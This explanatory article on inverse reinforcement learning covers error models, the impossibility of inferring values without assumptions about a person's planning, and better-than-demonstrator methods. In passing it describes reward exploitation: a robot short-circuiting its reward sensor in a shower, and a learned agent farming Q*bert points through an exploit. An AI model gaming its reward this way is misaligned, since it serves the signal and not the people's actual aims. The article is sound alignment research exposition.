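# Separating human values from human mistakes in inverse reinforcement learning

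## Inferring what people want from what they do

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine learning methods for inferring what someone wants from what they do. Its inventors wanted to teach machines skills by demonstration and to explain the behaviour of animals and people. Researchers in AI safety later took it up because it seemed to offer a way to give machines human values without writing those values down. But people make mistakes, and a program that treats every action as evidence of what someone wants will draw false conclusions from the mistakes. To serve people's aims better than they do themselves, a program therefore needs some account of which actions were mistakes. Critics argue that this account is as hard to supply as the values themselves, in which case IRL would not avoid the original difficulty.

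### From rewards to behaviour and back

Suppose Anna drives to work each morning and can take the motorway or a slower back road through the woods. At any moment she is in some *state*, which consists of where the car is, what time it is and how heavy the traffic looks. In each state she has a set of *actions*, such as turning off or staying on. The *transition probabilities* give the chance that an action leads to each possible next state, since she can't be certain of the result. A lorry may have broken down past the next junction, for example. Her *policy* is the rule that gives her action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The *reward function*, R, is a numerical score for states and actions that represents what she wants. Every minute on the road might score −1 if Anna cares only about time, while the woodland gets a positive score if she cares about trees.

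Put these pieces together, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and the result is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a sequence of choices. The *value* of a policy is the total discounted reward that it brings on average. The value of taking one action now and acting as well as possible afterwards has its own symbol, Q:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

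In words, Q is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the action leads.

In reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward function R, and a program finds a policy of high value, mostly by trial and error. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that chess suits this method well because the reward is obvious: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw. Nobody has such a formula for cleaning a table. IRL instead starts from the behaviour of a *demonstrator*, who may be a person or a simulated agent, and looks for the reward function behind it.

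Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) restates his definition of the task as determining the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs and a model of its environment. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal and derived three algorithms for choosing among them. Both formulations assume that the demonstrator is optimising something. Ng and Russell knew that this was a simplification, and according to *Learning from humans* (2018), an introduction to the field in The Gradient, they listed suboptimal behaviour among the important problems still to solve.

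### Why infer a reward at all?

A program could skip the reward and copy Anna's policy directly, as imitation learning does. Ng and Russell argued for inferring the reward, which is harder, because the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". If the council opens a tunnel, a program that knows Anna wants speed can plan a new route, but a record of her past turnings doesn't cover a junction she has never met. The reward is also much shorter to write down than a policy, which has to cover every state separately. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that the learned reward remains a useful starting point for a different agent in a mildly different setting.

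Learning a reward function could also let a program do better than the demonstrator. A copy of Anna's driving includes her wrong turnings, but a program with her reward function can search for a policy that serves her ends better than her own does. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives this as one of the main reasons to prefer rewards to policies. It is also the most demanding use of the method. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that a program can come close to an expert's performance, as measured by the expert's own unknown reward, even if it never recovers that reward. A program can therefore match a good driver with the wrong R, but this result does not show that it can improve on a bad one.

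Rawat and Rust describe an IRL system for Google Maps, trained on 110 million trips, that estimated how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

It is easy to see why people who doubted that anyone could write down human values found this attractive. Even driving is hard to write down. The Gradient's article imagines a designer who must list every behaviour that matters and then decide exactly how much more a pedestrian counts than a stop sign. Omissions are as bad as wrong weights. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, observe that a reinforcement learning agent is indifferent to whatever its reward function leaves out, so the designer has to specify what the agent should avoid as well as what it should do, and the first list is much the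 longer one. Now replace driving with everything people care about. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, credit Russell above all with the proposal to use IRL for learning human values, with a view to machines far more powerful than any person. They call it promising, partly because any record of human behaviour is potential data, and then spend the rest of the essay on what can go wrong. (The now common practice of training language models on people's judgements of their answers is a relative of the same idea.)

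### The error model inside the formula

The first obstacle that Ng and Russell met was an excess of answers. If R is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, so the zero reward explains any behaviour whatever. They dealt with this by preferring rewards that are small and that make the demonstrator's action beat the next best by a wide margin. Ramachandran and Amir took a different line and kept all the candidates, with a probability attached to each. Let D be the observed pairs of states and actions, (s₁, a₁), (s₂, a₂) and so on. Bayes' rule then gives

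$$P(R \mid D) \;\propto\; P(R)\,\prod_i P(a_i \mid s_i, R)$$

The left side is the posterior, the probability of a reward function given the behaviour. P(R) is the prior, its probability before observing the behaviour. The product is the likelihood, the probability of the observed actions if the demonstrator wanted R. Multiplying the probabilities of the individual actions assumes that the demonstrator's policy stays the same over time and depends only on the current state.

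Human mistakes enter through the likelihood, P(a | s, R), which is the probability that someone who wants R would take action a in state s. Specifying it requires an *error model*, which is an assumption about how often, and in what direction, such a person fails to do what is best for R. Assuming that people make no errors is also an error model.

The optimal model assumes no errors, so the action with the highest Q has probability 1 and every other action has probability 0. This makes it brittle. Suppose Anna takes the back road four times and the motorway once on five mornings with identical traffic, and the two candidate rewards are for speed and for woodland. A perfect optimiser of speed would never take the back road, and a perfect optimiser of woodland would never take the motorway, so both rewards have zero likelihood and the formula can't be used to choose between them.

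The usual repair is *Boltzmann rationality*, which takes its name and its form from statistical physics. Better actions are exponentially more likely, and the mistakes are random:

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a'))}$$

The number β sets how reliable the demonstrator is. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she approaches the optimal model. With two options, her choice probabilities depend only on β and the gap between the options' Q values. Suppose β = 1 and the gap is 1, in favour of the motorway if Anna wants speed and the back road if she wants woodland. She then takes the better road with probability e/(1 + e), about 73 percent, and the worse one with probability 27 percent. The likelihood of the five mornings is 0.27⁴ × 0.73, or about 0.004, if she wants speed, and 0.73⁴ × 0.27, or about 0.077, if she wants woodland. From even prior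 odds, the posterior for woodland is 95 percent. If the modeller thought Anna much less reliable and set β = 0.1, the posterior would be only 57 percent.

Suppose the data and prior stay the same, and only the assumption about Anna's mistakes changes. The modeller now believes she has the journey times backwards, so she thinks the back road is quicker by as much as it is actually slower. She would then take the back road 73 percent of the time whether she wants speed or cares only about woodland. The two likelihoods are equal, so the posterior stays at 50 percent, and a thousand more mornings would not change it.

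Even the randomness in the Boltzmann model can be interpreted in more than one way. Economists had arrived at the same formula in their own models of choice, which Rawat and Rust trace to work from the 1970s and 1980s. In those models, a person always chooses what is best for her, but part of her reward is visible only to her. On this interpretation, Anna took the motorway that one morning because she needed petrol, which nobody recorded. Both interpretations give the same probabilities, so the formula fits equally well whether Anna made a mistake or did what she wanted.

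*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows that inference under the standard softmax model still produces a well-defined reward when the demonstrator's behaviour comes from some other process, but that this reward need not be the demonstrator's own.

### Planners, and what it costs to pick the wrong one

Armstrong and Mindermann have a convenient notation for all this. A *planner*, p, is a map that takes a reward function and returns a policy, so that

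$$p(R) = \pi$$

where π is the policy that the demonstrator follows. The planner contains all of her rationality and all of her biases. The optimal model is one planner and the Boltzmann model with β = 1 is another; an error model, in general, fixes which planner is in play. A pair of planner and reward that together produce the observed policy is a *decomposition* of it. Anna's habit of taking the back road about three mornings in four has at least two: a well-informed planner with a taste for woodland, and a misinformed planner with a taste for speed.

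Both predict her driving equally well. The difference shows when a machine acts on her behalf, and the measure of it is *regret*, the value lost by following one policy when the best policy for the true reward was available:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R)(s) = V^{*}_{R}(s) - V^{\pi}_{R}(s)$$

Here V\* is the value of the best policy for R, starting from state s, and V^π is the value of the policy actually followed. Suppose Anna wants speed, but her new self-driving car, built on the well-informed planner, has inferred that she loves trees. It takes the back road every day, at a regret of 1 per trip. When Anna drove herself, she took the back road 73 percent of the time, for an average regret of 0.73 per trip. The car makes her worse off by removing her supposed random errors, because those were the trips on which she took the faster road.

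### Ambiguities that more environments can and cannot remove

IRL researchers were familiar with ambiguity before anyone raised irrationality, and most of it is less worrying than it sounds. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes two classes of ambiguity, one of which is *representational*. Multiplying a reward function by a positive number, or adding the same constant to every state, leaves the optimal policy unchanged in every possible environment. Rewards of 1, 2, 3, 4 for four states are therefore equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1. The paper also puts the constant reward in this class, since no experiment can exclude it.

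Under the Boltzmann model, the scale of the reward trades off against β, so a gap of 2 with β = 0.5 gives the same 73 percent as a gap of 1 with β = 1. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of IRL in transport research, notes this and adds that adding a constant to the reward is harmless only if the length of the episode is fixed or otherwise controlled. If Anna could choose how long to stay on the road, a bonus for every minute would give her a reason to take longer.

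*Experimental* ambiguity is more serious, but it has a cure. The back road passes a bakery as well as a wood, and a liking for either would explain why Anna takes it. Move the bakery and see what she does. There is a general recipe for rewards that one environment cannot tell apart. Pick any function h of the states and set

$$R_h(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,h(s') - h(s)$$

This rewards Anna in advance for reaching a state and takes the reward back when she leaves it, so her choices stay the same. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) concludes that no estimator can separate such rewards using data from a single expert policy. But if the transition probabilities change while the scores stay fixed, the added rewards no longer cancel. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two environments with sufficiently different dynamics determine the reward up to a constant.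 Amin and Singh show that an experimenter who can set the dynamics freely needs a number of experiments that grows only logarithmically with the size of the problem.

These solutions require knowing the planner, the rule that leads from reward to behaviour. Amin and Singh assume that the demonstrator behaves optimally in every environment, and the two-environment result also assumes a known planner. Without that assumption there is a third ambiguity, which Armstrong and Mindermann trace to irrationality. Observing the demonstrator in many tasks may not resolve it. For example, if Anna moves to another town and gets journey times backwards there as well, she will again take the slow road through the trees, just as someone who loves trees would.

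One way to test whether a driver takes the slow road through the woods by mistake is to put a clock and a route display on her dashboard. If she then switches to the motorway, she probably wanted speed all along, but that inference assumes she uses the display sensibly. A driver who loves the woods but cannot resist trying to improve any number she is shown would switch too. New environments are still useful because they expose many errors in practice, but recognising those errors requires a premise about how the demonstrator plans, which behaviour alone does not provide. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that without any such premise, every reward function is compatible with everything the demonstrator does.

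## Why doing better than the demonstrator requires a model of mistakes

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, identified much the same difficulty less formally in 2015, two years before Armstrong and Mindermann published their proof. In his essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, he asked what a machine would need to know about a person to serve her better than she serves herself.

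He thought that using IRL to infer people's preferences from their behavior, and then acting on those preferences, was a promising approach to AI safety, partly because researchers could start building such systems straight away. But he worried about the underlying assumption that one can model a human being as an imperfect rational agent and extract the values she is imperfectly pursuing.

### The easy goal inference problem

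To isolate that assumption, Christiano set aside nearly every other difficulty. The machine has unlimited computation and the complete human policy, a lookup table that lists what the person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to "find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". Christiano called this the *easy goal inference problem* and thought it was still wide open.

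The table holds far more data than anyone could collect. Even if Anna received only a hundred yes-or-no signals, there would be about 10³⁰ possible sequences, each with its own row. The table includes the result of every experiment that anyone could run on Anna. One row gives her action after someone fits a clock to the dashboard, and another gives what she does in a different town. Talking is also an action, so there are rows for her answer to any question about why she likes the back road. The standard for success is also low, since the answer need not be exact or take the form of a reward function.

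So a researcher who fails at the easy problem can't blame small samples, slow computers or situations that nobody had a chance to observe. Christiano expected ordinary progress in AI to overcome many of these limits anyway, because there are plenty of reasons besides safety to build machines that predict people and match experts. He wanted to know what problem would remain. He thought cognitive science might solve it one day, but that cognitive scientists were more likely to say the question wasn't well defined.

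### From perfect prediction to the error model

His argument that something is left over goes roughly like this:

1. A perfectly accurate model of a person lets a machine imitate her, and no more.
2. To do better than she does, the machine must throw out some of her behaviour.
3. The error model determines what to throw out, and therefore which of her tendencies count as values.
4. Predictive accuracy cannot choose between error models that predict equally well.

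The limit on imitation is close to true by definition, and Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove it for a whole group of demonstrators. Suppose k experts answer questions, and f_i(y|x) is the probability that expert i gives answer y to question x. A model that learns to predict the answers from unlimited data ends up at the average of the experts:

$$\bar f(y|x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y|x)$$

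Expected reward is linear in these probabilities, so the model's expected reward is the average of the experts' and can't exceed the best expert's. The proof assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer every question, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a blend could beat the best expert without this assumption. With a single expert, the imitator's expected reward equals the expert's. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey of the field, describes this limit as part of the design, since an imitator is not generally supposed to beat its expert.

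A machine that does better than Anna must therefore sometimes act differently from her. If she loves trees, it should not copy her motorway mornings, but if she is in a hurry and misinformed, it should not copy her trips on the back road. Christiano wrote, "The error model isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair." Whoever picks the planner decides which of these descriptions fits Anna.

People can make this choice without noticing. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a video of two pilots in a cockpit. Someone attacks one of them, and he hits back by reflex. The blow may or may not reveal anything about what he values, but a modeller who runs the video through off-the-shelf action-recognition software has already taken a position, because the software either logs the blow as an action or leaves it out.

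In most of machine learning, modellers can correct a bad assumption by checking it against data. They could hold back the data from some of Anna's mornings, predict those mornings with each model, and keep the model that predicts best. This works for modelling her driving but can't identify her values, because the two accounts give every morning the same probability. It also isn't obvious what else to test. One could look for a principled account of what the human brain is optimising, but Christiano thought the most likely answer was reproductive success, and hardly anyone wants a machine to maximise that on their behalf.

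He also thought poorly of the error models then in use, which mostly added random noise to what the modeller observed or to what the person chose. "In fact humans are not rational agents with some noise on top," he wrote. He doubted that a model of human imperfections would be any easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour, but this is a hunch, since the essay offers no way to compare the two difficulties.

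### Bob the smoker

Anna's case is artificial, since it depends on an error of exactly the right size. Steinhardt and Evans give a more realistic example. Bob has smoked for many years and would keep smoking even if a treatment worked for everybody. He may be in denial about what cigarettes are doing to him, or convinced that he would relapse anyway.

One theory is that Bob values smoking, and another is that he doesn't but smokes because the addiction is powerful. Both correctly predict that he'll turn down the treatment, along with a great deal else about him. But they imply very different ways for a machine to help him. If Bob values smoking, offering him a cigarette now and then would be kind. Steinhardt and Evans expect a good assistant not to do this, and they deny that holding back is paternalism, because the aim is to act on Bob's values and not on someone else's. They conclude that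 standard IRL algorithms would miss his true values even with data from an infinite series of random counterfactual scenarios.

Taken literally, the two theories probably don't make the same predictions in every situation. If Bob is in denial, the lookup table may well have a row where a patient doctor shows him scans of his own lungs and he quits. Steinhardt and Evans claim only that the theory that he values smoking predicts well across a wide range of counterfactuals. A critic could answer that Christiano's table covers an even wider range.

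But suppose someone finds that row. Bob sees the scans, stops smoking, and tells his friends a year later that he is glad he did. Anyone who thought he never valued smoking will take this as evidence of his real values. Anyone who thought he did value it can say that the doctor frightened him out of a pleasure, or that a year without nicotine changed his tastes. The two sides disagree about which rows should count as Bob's considered view, and more rows wouldn't resolve that. The example therefore does support the claim that prediction can't determine the error model, but the reason is that someone has to decide which situations are revealing, not that such situations are lacking.

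Steinhardt and Evans think that humans choose between the theories about Bob by drawing on their experience of addiction and their insight into other people, and that this insight is hard to turn into formal assumptions. As a partial solution, they suggest that people's decisions may reflect their values better when they put more effort into deciding, for instance by thinking for longer, consulting experts or trying out the options first. If so, a machine could learn values by predicting what people would choose after enough reflection. This approach also relies on a model of mistakes, in which mistakes come from haste and ignorance. The model is fairly plausible, but Steinhardt and Evans say that turning it into a safe and workable algorithm remains a challenge.

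### Driving a car and designing a city

An engineer might reply that IRL already works. Google Maps uses it to recommend better routes than before, and building that system did not require working out how to infer the values of someone with an addiction.

Christiano grants that in a sufficiently narrow domain, people behave roughly rationally and a simple error model is roughly right, and he says that this has been good enough so far. He thought the approach could work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city, running a company or setting good policies, because the consequences of those decisions extend beyond any simple domain. Most of the consequences of Anna's route have happened by the time she parks at work, but a city planner's decision about where to put a ring road will still have consequences after the planner is dead. It would be risky to assume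 that he chose the location by pursuing his values about as well as possible, with only a little noise.

In a companion essay, *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, Christiano distinguishes two projects. *Ambitious value learning* aims to learn someone's preferences over very long-term outcomes. A machine that had learned Anna's could keep pursuing her goals after her death, and while she was alive it might adopt plans that look nothing like hers. *Narrow value learning* aims to learn the smaller goals she is pursuing now, such as getting an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a bug without creating new ones. The ambitious version has to cover questions on which people are uncertain or contradict themselves, such as how to weigh their own welfare against that of others, and Christiano doubts that there is always a single thing that a person wants.

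A later essay, *What is narrow value learning?*, distinguishes narrow from ambitious value learning by domain. A method is narrow if it produces the behaviour people want in some limited area and isn't expected to generalise to novel circumstances. By this definition, nearly all work on learning preferences is narrow, including most IRL, and the early IRL algorithms aimed only to match the demonstrator. Methods become less narrow as the domain grows. A program that works out what food Anna likes is very narrow, one that works out her life goals is much less so, and one that behaves well on every possible input is ambitious.

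Narrow value learning still needs an error model. Christiano's narrow assistant corrects only the mistakes that the user could recognise as mistakes, so she supplies the error model herself, one case at a time. This would probably be enough for Anna, who would say whether she minds being late once she saw a correct timetable. The approach helps less when a machine's plans are far better than any human's, because the user may find a proposal strange without there being a simple mistake for her to recognise.

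Even so, Christiano argued that researchers had been too quick to dismiss the narrow approach. People have some clear goals even when they are confused about their ultimate values: they want to stay in control of their AI systems, acquire resources and better understand what they want. A machine could pursue those goals as ingeniously as it can and leave questions of ultimate value to its owners. It could also help people deliberate by catching errors that work against their immediate aims. An outcome's value could then be defined as how good people would judge it to be after extensive deliberation of this kind. All this depends on a robust grasp of concepts like "meaningful control", which is a substantial requirement. If the approach worked, it would avoid the easy goal inference problem without solving it.

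### Machines that beat their demonstrators

A more awkward objection is that some programs outperform the people or programs they learn from, even though their designers never wrote down a theory of human error.

Zhang and colleagues trained language-model-style networks on records of human chess games from the website Lichess, limiting each network to games by players rated up to a certain level. The networks saw moves and results but no ratings. During play, they varied the *temperature*, which controls how strongly a network favours its most probable move. Near zero, it almost always plays that move. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500.

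This works because a low temperature favors the most common move in each position, as a vote among the players would. A weak player may play sensibly for twenty moves and then blunder, but different players blunder differently, so the most common move is often a good one. Zhang and colleagues prove that the method also works with a single expert whose errors are uniformly random. In their tests, it raised the estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average, but by much more in a few positions.

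A copy of Anna at low temperature would take the back road every day. That is an improvement if she loves trees, but if she is in a hurry, it leaves her worse off than her own driving did, just as the self-driving car did. Lowering the temperature therefore relies on an error model, the assumption that the most common action is the best one. This assumption fails when an error is systematic or when most people share it.

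The chess results fit this. A third network, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not play better than they did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its training data were less diverse, and note that a 1000-rated player plays like a noisy 1500-rated one, but a 1500-rated player doesn't play like a noisy 2000-rated one. This explanation is tentative because there were only three networks. They also say that a model's ability to remove errors is not evidence that it can find solutions beyond a human expert's ability.

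Rankings offer more. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, observe that ordinary IRL looks for a reward that makes the demonstrations appear nearly optimal, which ties the learner to the demonstrator's level. Their method, T-REX, looks for a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others. Given two recordings τ_i and τ_j, it trains a neural network r to predict which one ranks higher:

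$$P(\tau_i \prec \tau_j) = \frac{\exp \sum_{s\in\tau_j} r(s)}{\exp \sum_{s\in\tau_i} r(s) + \exp \sum_{s\in\tau_j} r(s)}$$

The symbol ≺ means "is worse than". Whatever is more common in the better recordings tends to earn a higher score, and a reinforcement learning program can then learn to do more of it than any recording shows. The formula also rules out the reward that is zero everywhere, because that reward can't explain a ranking.

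T-REX learned eight Atari video games from demonstrations by half-trained programs, and beat the best demonstration in seven. In Breakout it scored 221, against 32 for the best demonstration. In Hero, the one game it lost, it scored 0 against 13,235. In Q*bert it scored over 32,000 against 800, which is odd because the learned reward tracked the true score poorly. The program had found a repeatable way to earn points by luring an enemy off the edge.

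In the main experiments, the rankings came from the game's own score, which is the true reward. When Brown and colleagues asked paid workers to compare the recordings instead, the workers' rankings agreed with the score on between 63 and 88 percent of pairs, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. This shows that the judge need not be perfect. But the workers had read a description of the game's goal, so they only had to recognize good play. If Anna ranks her own trips while believing that the back road is quicker, she'll rank the back road highest, and T-REX will learn a reward that favors it.

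In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) removed the need for the judge. Their method, D-REX, trains a copy of the demonstrator, then makes the copy act more and more randomly, and ranks the results on the assumption that more noise means worse behaviour. This requires the demonstrator to be better than chance. When Anna is in a hurry and has her journey times backwards, she does worse than chance, taking the slow road 73 percent of the time instead of the 50 percent expected from a coin flip. Adding noise would make her take the slow road less often, so D-REX would rank her trips in reverse order.

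The same paper gives a condition that guarantees an improvement on the demonstrator:

$$J(\pi^{*}) - J(D) > \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty}{1-\gamma}$$

The left side is the gap between the best possible total reward and the demonstrator's. On the right, ε_Φ measures how far the new policy's behaviour is from the best policy's, and ‖ε‖∞ is the largest error in the learned reward at any state. With γ = 0.99 and an error of 0.01 per state, the guarantee applies only if the demonstrator's total reward is more than 2 below the best possible. It is easier to improve on a bad demonstrator than on a good one. But every quantity in the condition depends on the true reward, so nobody can check it from the demonstrations alone.

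Other methods make different assumptions. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) rewards a program for exploring as well as for resembling the expert. The paper acknowledges that the gains depend partly on whether seeking novelty helps in the task. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) assumes only that the demonstrator finds the demonstrations acceptable, not that they are nearly optimal. This assumption is weaker and, for many people, more realistic, but it is still an assumption about how their behaviour relates to what they want.

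How little extra information can suffice, and how necessary it is, comes out most clearly in the work of Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*. They learn from a crowd of demonstrators whose skill nobody knows. Each demonstrator i supplies a mixture of good and bad behaviour, with a share α_i that comes from the optimal policy:

$$\rho_i(s,a) = \alpha_i\,\rho^{*}(s,a) + (1-\alpha_i)\,\rho^{\mathrm{sub}}(s,a)$$

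Here ρ* and ρ^sub describe how often the optimal and the suboptimal policy produce each pair of state and action. Because the share of optimal behaviour differs from one demonstrator to the next, the program can sort the behaviour into two classes without labels. Unlike a majority vote, it doesn't need most of the behaviour to be good. Pan and colleagues report strong results even when the optimal share was between 5 and 15 percent for every demonstrator.

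But swapping the names of the two policies and replacing each α_i with 1 − α_i leaves every ρ_i unchanged. The data can separate the two classes but can't show which is the good one, so Pan and colleagues ask an expert. They say that one query is enough, though the method as they run it uses a few. One is enough because they assume that everyone's behaviour is a blend of the same two policies, which leaves only two ways to label it. Without that assumption, there are far more than two ways to divide what people do into values and mistakes, and a single answer no longer picks out the right one.

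## One behaviour fits many pairs of values and mistakes

Carl eats at a canteen that offers a doughnut or a salad, and on 80 percent of days he takes the doughnut. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, odds of four to one translate directly into a difference in value:

$$Q(\text{doughnut}) - Q(\text{salad}) = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$$

A modeller who stops here will conclude that Carl wants doughnuts. Her colleague thinks the sight of a doughnut tempts Carl, which adds 2 to its pull without making the lunch any better for him. If the colleague is right, the pull of 1.39 is the true difference plus 2, so the true difference is about −0.61 and Carl would be better off with the salad. Both modellers predict doughnuts on 80 percent of days, so observing more lunches cannot show which of them is right. Yet a machine built on her model would bring Carl a doughnut every day, while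 one built on his would bring a salad.

More generally, if temptation adds t instead of 2, the true difference is 1.39 − t. Since t could be any number (it would be negative if Carl were embarrassed to be seen with a doughnut), the true difference could be any number too.

The modellers could have Carl order lunch the evening before, with no doughnut nearby. Suppose he then picks the doughnut only 35 percent of the time, as expected if the true difference is −0.61. The colleague will take this as support for his account. But a reward function scores actions in particular states, and the smell of fresh doughnuts is part of the state, so his opponent can reply that Carl prefers the doughnut by 1.39 when he can smell it and the salad by 0.61 when he can't. The two accounts now predict the same choices in both situations, but they still differ on what to bring him for lunch.

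### Every reward function survives

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this trick works for any behaviour and any reward function. Like Christiano, they assumed that the machine starts with the person's exact policy, so it only has to split it into a planner and a reward function.

In their setting, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. The results still apply to Carl, whose choices look random and may depend on what he ate yesterday. A state can include the whole history so far, and a deterministic rule can imitate randomness, as a computer's random number generator does.

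Their first theorem states that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof is to choose the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives.

Such a planner describes a man who would take the doughnut four days in five whether he loved doughnuts, hated them, or cared only about owning a yacht. Nobody believes this of Carl, but observing him can't rule it out, which is all the theorem requires.

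Observation also can't exclude any planner that could produce the observed policy from some reward function. Behaviour does restrict which planners and reward functions can be paired, but it doesn't restrict the reward function on its own. For example, if Carl's planner is the Boltzmann one with β = 1, he must prefer doughnuts by 1.39.

An early version of the paper, *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), illustrates this with an experiment by Owain Evans and colleagues, who inferred the tastes of simulated agents walking among restaurants on a grid. The inference worked well, but Evans and colleagues considered only six planners, none of which worked against its own reward. Even then, one of their findings was that an agent either made very noisy decisions or was naive about its own future temptations. The noise was also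 ambiguous, because β trades off against the scale of the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann did not mean this as a criticism, since their own theorem implies that Evans and colleagues had to assume something.

### What the ambiguity can cost

If every reward function fits the person's behaviour, a machine might still try to choose a policy that does tolerably well whatever the person wants. A related problem shows that this can succeed only to a limited extent. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies a machine that receives its rewards through a faulty channel. In a state s with true reward R(s), the machine observes C_s(R(s)), where C is an unknown corruption function. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reward.

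"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves that if every reward function and every corruption function is possible, then any policy has a worst-case regret at least half as large as that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each possible world with one in which the true rewards are reversed.

Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1. In the mirror world, the true reward in each state is 1 − R(s), and the channel turns this number back into R(s), then corrupts it as in the original world. The machine therefore observes the same rewards in both worlds and behaves the same way. If it collects a total true reward of G over t steps in one world, it collects t − G in the other.

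Let M be the largest total that any policy could collect in the original world, and m the smallest. The largest possible total in the mirror world is then t − m. The machine's regret is M − G in the original world and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror world. The two regrets add up to M − m whatever the machine does, so one of them must be at least half of M − m. Applying this to the world where M − m is largest gives the bound.

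Carl's lunches show what "half" means here. Suppose a machine will choose ten lunches for him, and either each doughnut is worth 1 and each salad 0, or the other way round. If it serves k doughnuts, its regret is 10 − k in the first case and k in the second. Serving ten doughnuts therefore risks a regret of 10, while serving five of each guarantees a regret of 5, the lowest possible worst case. The machine can choose this even mix without ever having watched Carl.

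In IRL, the planner takes the place of the corruption function. The machine wants to see the best policy for the person's reward and sees the person's actual policy, which her planner may have distorted in any way at all. Armstrong and Mindermann write the bound as

$$\max_{R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)(s)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{2}\,\max_{\pi',\,R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi',R)(s)$$

where π is now the machine's policy. Their own theorem supplies the connection to behaviour. Since every R is compatible with what the person does, the R for which the machine's policy is worst is compatible too, and observation can't exclude it.

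A peer reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper objected that Everitt and colleagues had already proved this and that applying it to preferences took little work. That seems right, and the published version credits the bound to them. The objection is about credit and doesn't affect whether the bound holds.

The bound describes the worst case over every reward function, including ones no human has ever had, so it doesn't show that a machine watching Carl is likely to serve him badly. Everitt and colleagues call their result unsurprising, because if every corruption is possible, the observed reward has effectively no connection to the true one. They took the result as a reason to state precisely how the two are connected.

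Another reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann made a more practical complaint. The paper contains no experiment with humans, and the reviewer pointed out that people mostly use IRL to mimic someone who is good at a task, which existing methods do well enough and with some guarantees. This is true, but the theorems matter for the more ambitious use of IRL, in which a machine improves on what the person does.

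### Hume's gap

Armstrong and Mindermann see their result as an instance of the philosopher David Hume's eighteenth-century argument that nobody can derive what *ought* to be from premises that only describe what *is*. In their version, behaviour is the "is" and the reward function is the "ought", and inferring the reward function from behaviour requires an extra assumption about the planner.

The same gap appears in Bayes' rule, where the likelihood of the observed policy is now an average over planners:

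$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p)$$

The left side is undefined without P(p), the probability of each planner before any observation. More data about π can't supply P(p), because π is already fully known in the formula.

The parallel with Hume is good, though perhaps not perfect. What Carl wants might be an ordinary fact about him, like his blood pressure, that his behaviour doesn't settle. The gap would then be between two facts, and studying his brain might close it. But the modellers in the canteen could agree about everything that happens in Carl's brain when he smells a doughnut and still disagree about whether the smell misleads him or gives him a good reason to eat one. Hume's point applies fully to that dispute, because it is about what should count as a mistake.

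### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

Theorems of this kind are called *no free lunch* theorems, after a result about optimisation by David Wolpert and William Macready. They generally show that no learning method beats any other if every hypothesis counts equally. They seldom prevent learning in practice. The standard response is to favour some hypotheses over others. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of measurements, for example, and scientists get by because they prefer simple ones. The planner that ignores its reward function looks like a contrivance that the same preference should rule out.

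A program that learns the biases and the reward together also cannot rely on simplicity to separate them "without more assumptions." Rohin Shah, the series' editor, gave this summary in his introduction to *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong's retelling of the argument for a general audience.

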